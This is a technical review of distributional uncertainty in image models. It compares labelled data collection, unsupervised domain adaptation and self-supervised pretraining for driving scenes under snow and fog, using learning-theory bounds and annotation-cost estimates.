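# Broadening Training Data to Reduce Distributional Uncertainty: Labelled Collection, Domain Adaptation and Pretraining

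## Distributional uncertainty and the two ways to broaden training data

A machine-learning model tends to make more mistakes on inputs unlike the examples it was trained on. Researchers call the difference between the training data and the data a model receives in use *distribution shift*. *Distributional uncertainty* is uncertainty about a prediction that arises because the input is unlike the training data. One way to reduce it is to train on broader data. A developer can collect new examples and pay people to label them, or gather unlabelled examples and use a training method that doesn't need labels for them. The choice matters most for systems whose mistakes can injure people.

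Suppose developers train a car's vision system on photographs of one sunny city. The system performs semantic segmentation, assigning every pixel to a class such as road, sidewalk or pedestrian. The car then drives through another town under snow, where the road and sidewalk are both white and the kerb between them is hidden.

Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021), in *ACDC*, measured something close to this. They recorded Swiss streets in fog, rain and snow and at night, and professional annotators labelled 4,006 of the images. They then tested HRNet, a strong segmentation network of the time, trained on Cityscapes, a set of clear-day street scenes. The usual score, mean intersection over union (mIoU), runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well the predicted regions match the true ones, averaged over classes. HRNet scored 80.4 on Cityscapes and 35.1 on the Swiss snow images. When the same network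 was trained on labelled images of all four bad conditions, it scored 76.3 on the snow images, so most of the loss came from what the training data lacked.

The camera and the country changed along with the weather, so snow alone does not explain the 45-point drop. A better network did not help. HRNet easily beats RefineNet, an older design, when both train on the Swiss images, but after training on Cityscapes, RefineNet scored 43.3 on the snow images, eight points above HRNet.

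### Three sources of uncertainty

Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, define distributional uncertainty as the uncertainty that comes from a mismatch between the training and test distributions. They separate it from two other kinds. Data uncertainty comes from noise or from classes that overlap, as when a distant pixel straddles a kerb, and no amount of training removes it. Model uncertainty is doubt about which parameter values the training data support, and it shrinks as the training set grows. They write the prediction for a new input as an average over all three:

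$$P(y \mid x^*, \mathcal{D}) = \int\!\!\int P(y \mid \mu)\; p(\mu \mid x^*, \theta)\; p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\; d\mu\, d\theta$$

The left side is the probability of the label $y$ for a new input $x^*$, given the training set $\mathcal{D}$. On the right, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and $\mu$ for a list of class probabilities, such as 0.9 for road and 0.1 for sidewalk. The formula is easiest to read from the right:

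- $p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})$ is the model uncertainty: how plausible each setting of the parameters is in the light of the training data.
- $p(\mu \mid x^*, \theta)$ is the distributional uncertainty: for one setting of the parameters, how plausible each list of class probabilities is for this input. It should be narrow for a familiar input and flat for an unfamiliar one.
- $P(y \mid \mu)$ is the data uncertainty: the chance of each label once the list is fixed. If $\mu$ gives road 0.5, the label is still a coin toss.

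The two integral signs, with $d\mu$ and $d\theta$, mean that the formula averages over every possible list and every possible setting, weighted by plausibility.

That averaging hides the source of the doubt. Suppose there are only two classes, road and sidewalk. For a blurred pixel on a dry kerb, the model puts all its weight on the list (0.5, 0.5). For a snow-covered pixel, it gives equal weight to every list from (0, 1) to (1, 0). Both cases average to (0.5, 0.5), so a user who sees only the final prediction cannot tell them apart. Entropy, which measures how evenly spread a set of probabilities is, can be used to distinguish them. The averaged prediction has an entropy of 1 bit in both cases, but the individual lists have an average entropy of 1 bit for the kerb and about 0.72 bits for the snow. The mutual information is the first entropy minus the second, which is 0 for the kerb and about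 0.28 bits for the snow. Malinin and Gales propose it as one of the measures of distributional uncertainty.

Distributional uncertainty is easier to define than to estimate. In one test, researchers added heavy noise to images of handwritten digits and looked for a score that would separate the digits from characters of other alphabets. Entropy and mutual information both failed. Differential entropy, which directly measures how flat the middle term is, separated the two sets almost perfectly, scoring 99.8 where guessing would score 50.

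Many authors use two kinds of uncertainty instead of three: aleatoric, which training cannot remove, and epistemic, which a better model or better data would remove. Distributional uncertainty then counts as epistemic. Malinin and Gales (2019) themselves merged the two in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, treating both terms as names for "knowledge uncertainty". Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues (2021) repeat the three-part integral in *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*, but note that most methods separate only model and data uncertainty. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* argues that the two-way split is too coarse to cover all the quantities that researchers want to discuss.

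Calling distributional uncertainty epistemic means claiming that broader data can remove it. David Williams, who wrote an Oxford doctoral thesis on the subject, qualifies that claim in a blog post, *Distributional Uncertainty*. A classifier with three possible outputs will get every object of a fourth class wrong, however many images it trains on. The error is irreducible unless the developer adds an output for the new class or a catch-all "undefined" output.

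### Extra error and reported doubt

The phrase "distributional uncertainty" covers two quantities that can diverge: the extra error that a shift causes, such as the points HRNet lost, and the uncertainty in a model's output for an unfamiliar input, which the integral describes.

Suppose a car's image classifier gets 600 of 1,000 snow scenes right, with an average confidence of 70 percent. After its developers broaden the training data, it gets 800 right, with an average confidence of 95 percent. The errors have halved, but confidence now exceeds accuracy by 15 points, up from 10. The remaining errors are also harder to spot. Even if the model is fully certain of all 800 right answers, its confidence in the 200 wrong ones must average at least 75 percent for the overall average to reach 95. Before the change, confidence in the wrong answers could have averaged as little as 25 percent. A rule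 that slows the car whenever confidence drops might have caught many of the earlier errors but may miss most of those that remain.

Wang, Long and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation*, observed this pattern in real models. They compared methods that adapt a classifier to new kinds of unlabelled images, on 12 tasks built from pictures of everyday objects. As accuracy rose from the unadapted model to the newest method, the gap between confidence and accuracy widened. The standard fix, temperature scaling, softens a model's scores by a factor chosen on labelled examples, which the new domain lacks. Using labelled examples from the old domain gives an overly optimistic estimate because, as *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains, accuracy there stays higher even after adaptation. Wang and colleagues propose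 a partial solution that gives more weight to the old examples that most resemble the new ones.

Their result concerns the adaptation methods of 2020 and does not show that every model trained on broader data becomes overconfident. Training on labelled data does not guarantee sensible confidence either. Sakaridis and colleagues tested networks trained on their labelled bad-weather images. Their scoring rule rewards low confidence on regions too degraded for annotators to identify from the image alone. One of the networks, DeepLabv3+, scored 67.8 with its own confidence values, less than the 70.0 it scored when every pixel was declared certain.

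### Kinds of shift

The *source domain* is the setting the labelled training data came from, and the *target domain* is the setting where the model must work. They can differ in several ways, and each kind of difference requires different data.

In a *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes, but the distribution of labels for a given input, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. The usual example is snow on a street, which changes how a sidewalk looks but not its label. In a *label shift*, the class frequencies $p(y)$ change, but the appearance of each class, $p(x \mid y)$, stays the same. A model trained in a city with few cyclists and used in one with many will too often classify an ambiguous figure as a pedestrian, because cyclists were rare in its training data.

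In a *concept shift*, the correct label for the same input changes, so $p(y \mid x)$ differs between the domains. Williams (2024) gives a possible example in *Learning Distributional Uncertainty Estimation for Semantic Segmentation*, comparing a city street with a scene from the New Forest and asking which parts of the second count as "road". The answer could depend on the surface, on whether a vehicle can cross it, or on the local rules. The same strip of gravel could have different labels in two places with different rules, and more photographs of gravel would not show which rule applies.

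Moving a model to a real setting mixes these shifts, and it can also introduce objects that the training labels don't cover. Gawlikowski and colleagues describe a network trained on cats and dogs that is given a picture of a bird. The network will probably favor one class rather than split the probability evenly. If the bird's features fit "cat" badly and "dog" even worse, the network puts most of the probability on "cat".

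### Labels, adaptation and pretraining

In the labelled route, developers collect images from the target domain, annotators label them, and the model trains on the enlarged set. The aim is better *coverage*, meaning how much of the range of inputs met in use the training data represent. When Sakaridis and colleagues trained HRNet on Cityscapes and the Swiss images together, it scored 74.8 on the Swiss set. Its score on the old domain, Cityscapes, was 81.2, slightly above the 80.4 it reached when trained on Cityscapes alone.

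One of the two main ways to use unlabelled data is *unsupervised domain adaptation* (UDA), which trains on labelled source data together with unlabelled target data. Many current UDA methods rely on *pseudo-labels*, which a model assigns to unlabelled examples and training then treats as correct. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ICM*, build on a version in which a "teacher" network labels the bad-weather images, and a "student" network learns from these and from labelled clear-weather images. The teacher's parameters are a slow running average of the student's. The method gives pseudo-labels less weight when the teacher is confident about fewer pixels. This limits the damage from bad pseudo-labels, but the student still trains on the teacher's mistakes, such as a snowy sidewalk labelled as road.

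*Self-supervised pretraining* uses unlabelled data, which need not come from the target domain. The training task, such as filling in hidden parts of an image, is made from the data themselves. A large model pretrained this way on very broad data and later adapted to many tasks is called a *foundation model*. Adapting it usually means *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller set of labelled examples. If those examples come only from the source domain, this is called *source-only fine-tuning*. It takes less compute to freeze the pretrained network and train only a smaller network on top of it. For one segmentation test, *DINOv3* (2025) describes training a decoder of 927 million parameters on top of a frozen image model of 7 billion.

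Developers often combine the two forms. Li and colleagues adapted a smaller DINOv3 model from Cityscapes to the unlabelled Swiss images and reached 75.7 mIoU over all four bad conditions, roughly matching the 75.0 that HRNet reached in 2021 with the Swiss labels. This does not show that the labels are redundant, because the 2026 network began with much broader pretraining and there is no result for the same network trained on the Swiss labels. The team also used a labelled validation set of 406 Swiss images to tune the method. They report that many existing adaptation methods still fail on snow-covered sidewalks.

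### Reducing or detecting

The methods so far try to make the model right more often on unfamiliar inputs. In another post, *Distributional Shift and Distributional Uncertainty*, Williams distinguishes reducing distributional uncertainty by training on broader data from detecting the inputs where it is high and having the system act cautiously. For example, a self-driving car that detects an unfamiliar stretch of road ahead can stop smoothly and hand over to a person.

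Williams regards reducing distributional uncertainty and detecting it as complementary, but he focuses on detection, partly because he expects it to be easier. A detector only has to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, whereas a model that handles unfamiliar inputs must also classify them correctly. He also doubts that distributional uncertainty will ever be reduced enough in every setting. A model specialised for one narrow task tends to beat a general one at that task but has more distributional uncertainty elsewhere. Small networks suit a robot's limited onboard computers but cover a narrower range of inputs, and training a large network may cost more than a project can afford.

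Detecting a shift does not help the car locate the sidewalk, and a car that stops whenever it snows is of little use in a snowy town. The model's ordinary confidence is also a poor detector, because it becomes less reliable as the shift grows, according to experiments that Williams reviews. A good detector therefore needs training too, and Williams, De Martini and colleagues (2024) showed in *Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data* that this training can also use unlabelled data.

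Williams says little in the post about what it costs to reduce distributional uncertainty. He writes that collecting and annotating large amounts of data is "very costly", and that using lots of unlabelled data is "perhaps costly in a different way". His thesis adds rough figures of 1.5 hours to annotate and check one Cityscapes image and hundreds of thousands of dollars to train one large general-purpose vision model. These figures don't show a developer how much of the error in a given target domain each route removes for the money, or whether the remaining mistakes, especially the confident ones, are rare enough for a system that can injure people.

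## What theory says labels add to unlabelled data

A developer with many labelled clear-weather images and many unlabelled snow images knows what snowy streets look like, but has no direct evidence of which white strip is the sidewalk. Learning theorists have worked out which facts only a target label can supply, and what a developer has to assume to manage without one. Their results are inequalities and worst cases, so they don't predict the score of any particular network.

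### The bound and the term that needs labels

The best-known result is an inequality for two-class problems from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*. Take a classifier $h$ from a fixed set $\mathcal{H}$, such as all the possible settings of one network. Write $R_S(h)$ for its error rate in the source domain and $R_T(h)$ for its error rate in the target domain. Then

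$$R_T(h) \;\le\; R_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + \lambda$$

- $R_S(h)$ is the ordinary source error, which labelled source examples can estimate.
- $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$, the HΔH-divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of inputs are from the viewpoint of $\mathcal{H}$. Any two classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ disagree on some share of the source inputs and some share of the target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those shares, over all pairs.
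- $\lambda$ is the lowest total of source error and target error that any single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ reaches.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier that attains $\lambda$. On target inputs, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement on target inputs exceeds their disagreement on source inputs by at most half the divergence. On source inputs, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most $R_S(h) + R_S(h^*)$. Adding these up gives the bound.

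The divergence doesn't depend on labels, so it can be estimated from unlabelled images from both domains. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) describes how to do this by training a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the best such classifier misclassifies a fraction $a$ of the source inputs and a fraction $b$ of the target inputs, the estimate is $2(1 - a - b)$. Suppose it misclassifies 10 percent of both clear and snowy scenes. Half the divergence is then 0.8, and a model with 5 percent source error has a bound of 0.85 plus $\lambda$, which is useless for a two-class task, where random guessing has an error of 0.5. For two districts of one city, where the second classifier might be wrong 45 percent of the time on each, the bound drops to 0.15 plus $\lambda$.

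A finite sample adds a margin to this estimate. The margin depends on the VC dimension of $\mathcal{H}$, the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. With a VC dimension of 100 and 100,000 unlabelled inputs from each domain, the margin at 95 percent confidence is about 0.63. Ten million inputs from each domain reduce it to about 0.07. Networks with millions of parameters usually have far larger VC dimensions, so the bound is not usable as a numerical guarantee for them, but it is still useful for separating the sources of error.

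A developer cannot estimate $\lambda$ from unlabelled data, because its definition includes the error on target labels. With some target labels, the developer can train one classifier on both labelled sets and add its errors in the two domains to get an upper estimate. HRNet's good scores in both clear and bad weather after joint training suggest that $\lambda$ is fairly small for those two domains, but getting this evidence took thousands of target labels. A more flexible $\mathcal{H}$ tends to lower $\lambda$, since it is more likely to contain a classifier that works well in both domains, but it also tends to raise the divergence because it contains more ways of telling the domains apart.

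Many adaptation methods try to reduce the divergence directly. A domain-adversarial method trains a network to encode source and target images so similarly that a second network cannot tell them apart, while keeping the source error low. Wu, Winston and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, point out that this reduces two terms of the bound but can increase the third by an arbitrary amount. A change in class frequencies is enough to raise the target error. Suppose cyclists make up 50 percent of the figures in the source city and 80 percent in the target city, and the rest are pedestrians. If the encodings match perfectly, any classifier that uses them must call the same share of figures cyclists in both cities. A classifier with no source errors calls half of them cyclists, so it mislabels at least 30 percent of the figures in the target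 city, even though the developer sees zero source error and zero divergence.

### Two labellings that fit the same data

The bound applies to a simple learner that only minimises source error, so a cleverer algorithm might not need both a small divergence and a small $\lambda$. Many researchers hoped that covariate shift, where the right label for any given input stays the same, would make up for one of them. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that it does not. Their two theorems cover every learner that has labelled source data and unlabelled target data:

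- Covariate shift with a small $\lambda$ is not enough to guarantee success.
- Covariate shift with a small divergence is not enough either.

In both cases, for any learner and any sample sizes, some problem meets the assumptions but leaves the learner with a target error of at least 1/2, with probability at least 1/2.

Suppose every target input lies outside the range of the source inputs. Under labelling A, the right label for every target input is 1, and under labelling B it is 0. Both labellings agree with every source label, and covariate shift holds under both because no input occurs in both domains. A classifier that gives the label 1 to 70 percent of the target inputs is wrong on 30 percent of them under A and 70 percent under B. For any classifier, the two errors add up to 1, so at least one of them is at least 1/2. More unlabelled target inputs would not help a learner choose between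 A and B, because the inputs have the same distribution under both.

A small divergence does not guarantee that the learner will do well on the target domain. For example, the source inputs could lie on a line at the odd multiples of a tiny spacing, all labelled 0, with the target inputs at the even multiples. Each classifier assigns the label 1 to everything below some cutoff and 0 to everything above it. Any stretch of the line contains nearly equal shares of the two domains, so the divergence is tiny. The target labels could still be all 0, in which case $\lambda$ is zero, or all 1, in which case $\lambda$ is close to 1.

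The construction can be modified to keep $\lambda$ small. The source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.85 and 0.95 and label 1 everywhere else. The target inputs all lie between 0.95 and 1, at points that never occur in the source. If the target labels are all 1, a cutoff at 1 makes no target errors and is wrong on 10 percent of the source. If they are all 0, a cutoff at 0.85 makes no target errors and is wrong on 5 percent of the source. So $\lambda$ is at most 0.1 in either case, and the learner still cannot distinguish the two cases.

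Reweighting, a popular remedy, gives more weight to the source examples that most resemble the target inputs. In the same example, those are the ones between 0.95 and 1. They all have the label 1, so a reweighted learner chooses the cutoff at 1, which is right on every target input if the target labels are 1 and wrong on every one if they are 0. Training on the source without reweighting chooses the cutoff at 0.85, which gives the opposite results. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that reweighting can greatly help or harm a model, and that the data look the same to the developer in both cases.

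These cases are contrived. Nobody expects snow to swap the labels of roads and sidewalks, and the paper acknowledges that adaptation works in practice. The theorems rule out only guarantees that rest on those pairs of assumptions. But they also show that covariate shift is a weak assumption for images. Pictures from two cameras almost never match pixel for pixel, so assuming that identical inputs have identical labels excludes almost nothing. Successful adaptation to snow must therefore depend on some further regularity, such as similar-looking strips usually having the same label.

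A single labelled target example would distinguish A from B. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, studied how much unlabelled data it takes to replace such an example. In their hardest case, every target input has the same label and the learner only has to find out which. Half the source examples are of kinds that occur in the target and have the right label, and the other half have the opposite label. One target label solves the problem. Without it, the learner needs some input to appear in both the labelled source sample and the unlabelled target sample. There are about $10^{30}$ possible black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels. For inputs like these, the formula that Redko and colleagues give for this result implies that a learner needs at least 870 trillion examples in total to be 90 percent sure of an error below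 10 percent. Even if labels vary smoothly from one input to the next, the required sample still grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions.

### How many source labels a target label replaces

Most real problems fall between these extremes, where source labels help but target labels help more. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, worked out the exchange rate. For most of the paper they assume that the best classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ for the source is also the best for the target. They measure any other classifier by its excess error, meaning its error above that of the best one, written $\mathcal{E}_S(h)$ in the source and $\mathcal{E}_T(h)$ in the target. The *transfer exponent* $\rho$ is the smallest number for which some constant $C$ satisfies, for every classifier in $\mathcal{H}$,

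$$\mathcal{E}_T(h)^{\rho} \;\le\; C\,\mathcal{E}_S(h)$$

Suppose $C = 1$ and a classifier has 10 percent excess error in the target. If $\rho$ is 1, it has at least 10 percent excess error in the source too, so source labels will reveal the problem. If $\rho$ is 2, its excess error in the source may be only 1 percent, and if $\rho$ is 3, only 0.1 percent. The exponent tends to be high when the source has few examples of the situations that matter in the target, as in a set of street scenes where hardly any kerbs are hidden.

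With $n_S$ labelled source examples and $n_T$ labelled target examples, the best achievable excess error in the target is of the order of

$$\min\left\{\left(\frac{d}{n_S}\right)^{\frac{1}{(2-\beta_S)\,\rho}},\;\; \left(\frac{d}{n_T}\right)^{\frac{1}{2-\beta_T}}\right\}$$

Here $d$ is the VC dimension, and $\beta_S$ and $\beta_T$ range from 0 to 1, with higher values for cleaner labels. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that no learner can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor across all problems with the same parameters. They also give an algorithm that achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors.

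If the noise is the same in both domains, the two terms are equal when $n_T = d\,(n_S/d)^{1/\rho}$. The table applies this formula to a million source labels, with $d = 100$ and both noise parameters at 0, the hardest setting. It ignores constants and logarithms, so only the proportions are meaningful.

| Transfer exponent $\rho$ | Excess target error with a million source labels | Target labels that reach the same error |
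|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 10% | 10,000 |
| 3 | 22% | about 2,200 |
| 4 | 32% | 1,000 |

At an exponent of 2 and an excess error of 10 percent, each target label is as useful as 100 source labels. The ratio grows as the developer requires more accuracy. Reaching an excess error of 5 percent takes 40,000 target labels or 16 million source labels, a ratio of 400 to one. The exponent can also fall below 1 when the source is unusually informative, for example because it has more examples near the boundary between the classes. Source labels are then more useful than target labels.

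Because the rate is a minimum rather than a sum, a learner could discard the less informative of the two sets and lose only a constant factor. With a million source labels and an exponent of 2, adding 2,000 target labels barely changes the rate. With an exponent of 4, those 2,000 labels alone would give a better rate than the million source labels. A developer seldom knows the exponent, so Hanneke and Kpotufe designed their algorithm to work without it. The algorithm picks the classifier with the lowest source error from among those whose error on the labelled target examples is close to the lowest.

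They also use unlabelled target inputs to decide when to stop buying labels. Their procedure buys labels from both domains in growing batches. After each batch, it considers every classifier that fits the source labels about as well as the best one. If those classifiers agree with the best one on nearly all of the unlabelled target inputs, the source labels are enough to choose a classifier for the target, and the procedure stops. The total cost comes close to the lowest possible. The procedure is theoretical because it would have to search through all the classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$, and its guarantee depends on the two domains sharing a best classifier. If they don't, the source's best classifier has some excess error in the target that no number of source labels will remove.

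The older bound can be far too pessimistic, and the exponent also corrects this. In one of Hanneke and Kpotufe's examples, the source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 2, the target inputs evenly from 0 to 1, and the correct cutoff is 1/2. The interval from 0 to 1 contains all the target inputs but only half the source inputs, so half the HΔH-divergence is 0.5, and the bound on target error never falls below 0.5, the error rate of random guessing. Yet half the source examples fall within the target's range and are correctly labelled. The exponent is 1, and source labels are about half as good as target labels.

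Redko and colleagues use the bound to derive a formula for the best weighting of source and target examples. Let $A$ be the sum of half the divergence, $\lambda$ and the sampling margin. The formula gives the source examples no weight once the number of target labels exceeds $d/A^2$. With $d = 100$, this threshold is 10,000 target labels if $A$ is 0.1, and about 1,100 if $A$ is 0.3. The formula is only a guide, because it minimises an upper bound on the error and not the error itself. HRNet's results are at least compatible with it, since adding the clear-weather labels to the Swiss ones did not raise its score on the Swiss images.

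### Assumptions that let unlabelled data do the job

In some problems, a learner with labelled source data needs only unlabelled data from the target. Redko and colleagues describe one that reduces to three inputs on a line, at −1, 0 and 1, with the labels 1, 0 and 1. A classifier that can make only one cut will get at least one of them wrong. The source contains all three in equal numbers, while the target contains 0 and just one of the two ends. A learner that sees only the source cannot know which end to misclassify, and if it chooses badly it is wrong on half the target inputs. A few unlabelled target inputs show which end occurs, and the learner can then use the source labels to choose a cut that classifies every target input correctly.

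Ben-David and Urner built a general method on this idea. Their algorithm divides the input space into small boxes, discards every source example in a box that contains no target input, and trains on what is left. It provably works under four assumptions:

- Covariate shift holds.
- Each relevant region of the input space is at least half as common in the source as in the target.
- A gap separates the classes.
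- Some classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ makes no errors on the target and leaves such a gap as well.

The algorithm then needs no more labelled source data than ordinary learning, up to a constant that depends on the overlap. It also needs a large sample, which can be unlabelled target inputs.

A move to a rainier city could meet the overlap condition. If 30 percent of the source images and 60 percent of the target images show rain, rain is half as common in the source. A move from clear weather to snow fails the condition, since the source has no snow and the algorithm would have nothing left to train on. Even where the condition holds, the amount of unlabelled data required is a problem because it grows with the number of boxes. With a gap of 0.1, there are about 200 boxes for two-dimensional inputs and about $10^{15}$ for ten-dimensional inputs. An image has thousands of dimensions, so any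 practical method must rely on images having a much simpler structure than their pixel count suggests.

Self-training, in which a model learns from pseudo-labels, relies on such a structure and does not need the source to overlap with the target. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2021) analysed it in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*. They call two images neighbours if small changes, such as cropping or recolouring, could make them identical. They assume that each class is well connected, meaning that any small group of its images has a neighbourhood at least $c$ times as large as the group, with $c$ above 3. They also assume that images of different classes are rarely neighbours, and that the first pseudo-labels are wrong for less than a third of each class.

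The student model then learns to match the pseudo-labels while giving neighbouring images the same label. Most of the images around a small group of mislabelled ones have correct pseudo-labels, so the student can meet both objectives best by correcting the mistakes. Its error is at most $2/(c-1)$ times the error of the pseudo-labels, plus a term for neighbours that belong to different classes. If 10 percent of the pseudo-labels in each class are wrong and $c$ is 9, the student's error is at most 2.5 percent plus that term.

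Light fog probably meets these conditions. A model trained on clear streets still gets most foggy pixels right, and scenes with slightly more or less fog link the easy images to the hard ones. Snow-covered sidewalks probably fail the conditions. If the model classifies most of them as "road", far more than a third of the class starts out wrong, and the neighbours of a mislabelled sidewalk are mostly mislabelled sidewalks. Smoothing, which removes scattered mistakes, then makes this error more uniform across the class. Li and colleagues remark that many adaptation methods fail on snow-covered sidewalks, which fits this account, although they were not testing it. Verifying the one-third condition requires target labels, but a few dozen per class would be enough to reveal a gross failure.

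Contrastive pretraining is a form of self-supervised pretraining that teaches a network to give similar features to two altered versions of the same image and dissimilar features to different images. Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Connect, Not Collapse*, studied the case where a network pretrains this way on unlabelled images from both domains and then learns from source labels alone. Their condition compares how easily alterations can turn one kind of image into another. Suppose there are two classes, road and sidewalk, and two domains, clear and snowy. Let $w_{\text{both}}$ be the strength of the link between images that share class and domain, $w_{\text{class}}$ the strength for those that share only the class, $w_{\text{domain}}$ for those that share only the domain, and $w_{\text{none}}$ for those that share neither. In a simplified model, pretraining finds three patterns, with these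 strengths:

- Road against sidewalk: $w_{\text{both}} + w_{\text{class}} - w_{\text{domain}} - w_{\text{none}}$
- Clear against snowy: $w_{\text{both}} - w_{\text{class}} + w_{\text{domain}} - w_{\text{none}}$
- Clear roads and snowy sidewalks against clear sidewalks and snowy roads: $w_{\text{both}} - w_{\text{class}} - w_{\text{domain}} + w_{\text{none}}$

Suppose the four links are 10, 2, 4 and 1. The class pattern then has strength 7, the weather pattern 11 and the crossed pattern 5. A network with room for two patterns keeps the class and weather patterns. Of these, only the class pattern varies among clear images, so a classifier trained on clear labels uses it and also works on snow. If we swap two of the links, so that $w_{\text{class}}$ is 1 and $w_{\text{none}}$ is 2, the class pattern drops to 5 and the crossed pattern rises to 7. The network now keeps the crossed pattern instead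 of the class pattern. A classifier trained on clear labels then separates clear roads from clear sidewalks perfectly but gets every snowy image wrong, and a test on clear images would not reveal the failure.

The class pattern beats the crossed one exactly when $w_{\text{class}}$ exceeds $w_{\text{none}}$, and the weather pattern beats it exactly when $w_{\text{domain}}$ exceeds $w_{\text{none}}$. The first condition means that turning a snowy road into a clear road must be easier than turning a snowy sidewalk into one. Fog and rain seem likely to meet this condition. Under deep snow that hides the kerb, $w_{\text{class}}$ and $w_{\text{none}}$ may be about equal, and the theory then gives no guarantee. In the successful case, the classifier transfers even though the features still reveal the weather, which keeps the divergence between the domains large and makes the older bound useless.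 The theorem does not extend to a foundation model that learned by filling in hidden parts of images from other places.

All of these results depend on features that connect the two domains, and Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, asked what data a learner needs to find them. They assume that at least one feature map in a known collection preserves the information needed to classify the source, places every target input near some source input, and gives nearby inputs from the two domains the same label. The learner's task is to identify it. Suppose the collection has two candidates, the colour of a strip of ground and its position in the street:

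- Source labels are enough if the source is varied. Where some clear-weather roads are as pale as the sidewalks, colour fails on the source itself and the learner can discard it.
- Unlabelled target data are enough if colour and position both work on the source, but snow produces colours that the source never contained. Colour then fails to place the target near the source, while position succeeds.
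- The learner needs target labels if the new town has pale concrete roads and dark paved sidewalks. Every colour and every position is familiar, and the two features give opposite answers.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that these boundaries are sharp. Suppose a feature map passes every test that can be run on unlabelled data but still links inputs with different labels. Then every learner fails on some labelling of the target, however much unlabelled data it has.

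Few target labels may be needed in that third situation, because they only have to choose between candidates. If the wrong feature misclassifies half the target inputs, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of classifying ten random labelled target examples correctly. For larger collections of feature maps, the sufficient number of target labels grows with the complexity of the collection and with the inverse square of the tolerated error, so halving that error quadruples the number of labels. This number hardly depends on the size of the source set, rising by about a fifth when the source set grows from 100,000 to a million examples. The guarantee fails if no map in the collection suits both domains, and unlabelled data cannot reveal that either.

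## What labelled and unlabelled data cost

Getting a thousand labelled target examples can take one person a day or cost more than a million dollars. The cost depends on what each label has to contain, who is qualified to give it and how many people check it. Each unlabelled example is cheap, but choosing the useful ones and processing them can cost more than labels would have.

### Hours per road scene

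*The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) reports that fine labelling took at least 1.5 hours per image, including quality control. The 5,000 finely labelled images therefore took at least 7,500 hours. Annotators also labelled 20,000 images coarsely, in under 7 minutes each, by drawing rough polygons inside the objects. Coarse labelling produced about nine times as many labelled pixels per hour, and 97 percent of those pixels had the same class as in the fine version. But it leaves out the edges of objects, such as a kerb under snow.

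Bad weather roughly doubles the time it takes to label an image. Sakaridis and colleagues report 3.3 hours per image, or about 13,200 hours for their 4,006 Swiss images. Annotators first labelled only what they could recognise in the bad-weather image. They then used the surrounding video and a clear-weather picture of the same spot to fill in the gaps and correct mistakes. Checkers reviewed the labels after each stage. To get the clear-weather pictures, the team had to drive every route a second time and match the two recordings by GPS.

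Labelling the 2,500 images in *MUSES* (Brödermann, Bruggemann and colleagues, 2024) took 11,827 hours, about 4.7 hours each. The annotators also separated each car and person from its neighbours, and consulted laser scans and other sensor readings. They spent half of the time labelling from the camera image alone and the other half refining those labels with the additional sensor data.

Converting hours to dollars is harder because wages vary widely. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) cites annotation rates from about $1 to $50 an hour. At those rates, labelling one Swiss image would cost between $3.30 and $165. The rest of this section assumes $20 an hour, which puts the cost at $66 per image and about $106,000 for the 1,600 images in the Swiss training set.

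Labelling in 3D is much faster. For *KITTI-360* (2021), annotators labelled a 3D model of a stretch of street, which took about 3 hours per batch of 240 video frames, or 45 seconds per frame. Because all 240 frames show the same stretch, the labels add less coverage than the frame count suggests. The method also needs a good 3D scan. Brödermann and colleagues labelled 2D images instead because their laser scans deteriorated in bad weather, in one example too badly to label distant cars.

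### Disagreement between annotators

Cordts and colleagues had two annotators label the same 30 images, and they gave 96 percent of the pixels the same label. Agreement was 98 percent after excluding pixels that either annotator marked as unclear. Large regions such as road and sky make up most of the pixels, so agreement on small or distant objects could be much lower.

Harder judgements produce more disagreement. In *SAM 3*, Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) asked several people whether a proposed outline of an object was good enough to keep. One person's answer matched the majority of the others 75 percent of the time. The figure was about 82 percent when people judged whether every matching object in the image had an outline. A developer can reduce this noise by collecting several answers per item, but having three annotators label every item, as the team did for part of its test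 set, triples the price.

### Specialists

Medical images take less time to label than street scenes, but the annotators cost more. In *Segment Anything Model for Medical Images?* (2023), three doctors with ten years of experience outlined organs and other structures in 100 images, once from scratch and once starting from a model's outlines. Using the model's outlines made them about 25 percent faster and saved 1.31 minutes per image, which implies that labelling an image from scratch takes five to seven minutes. At an assumed $200 an hour, one doctor's labels cost roughly $20 per image. Using three doctors to settle disagreements would cost roughly $60 per image, about the same as labelling one snowy street scene.

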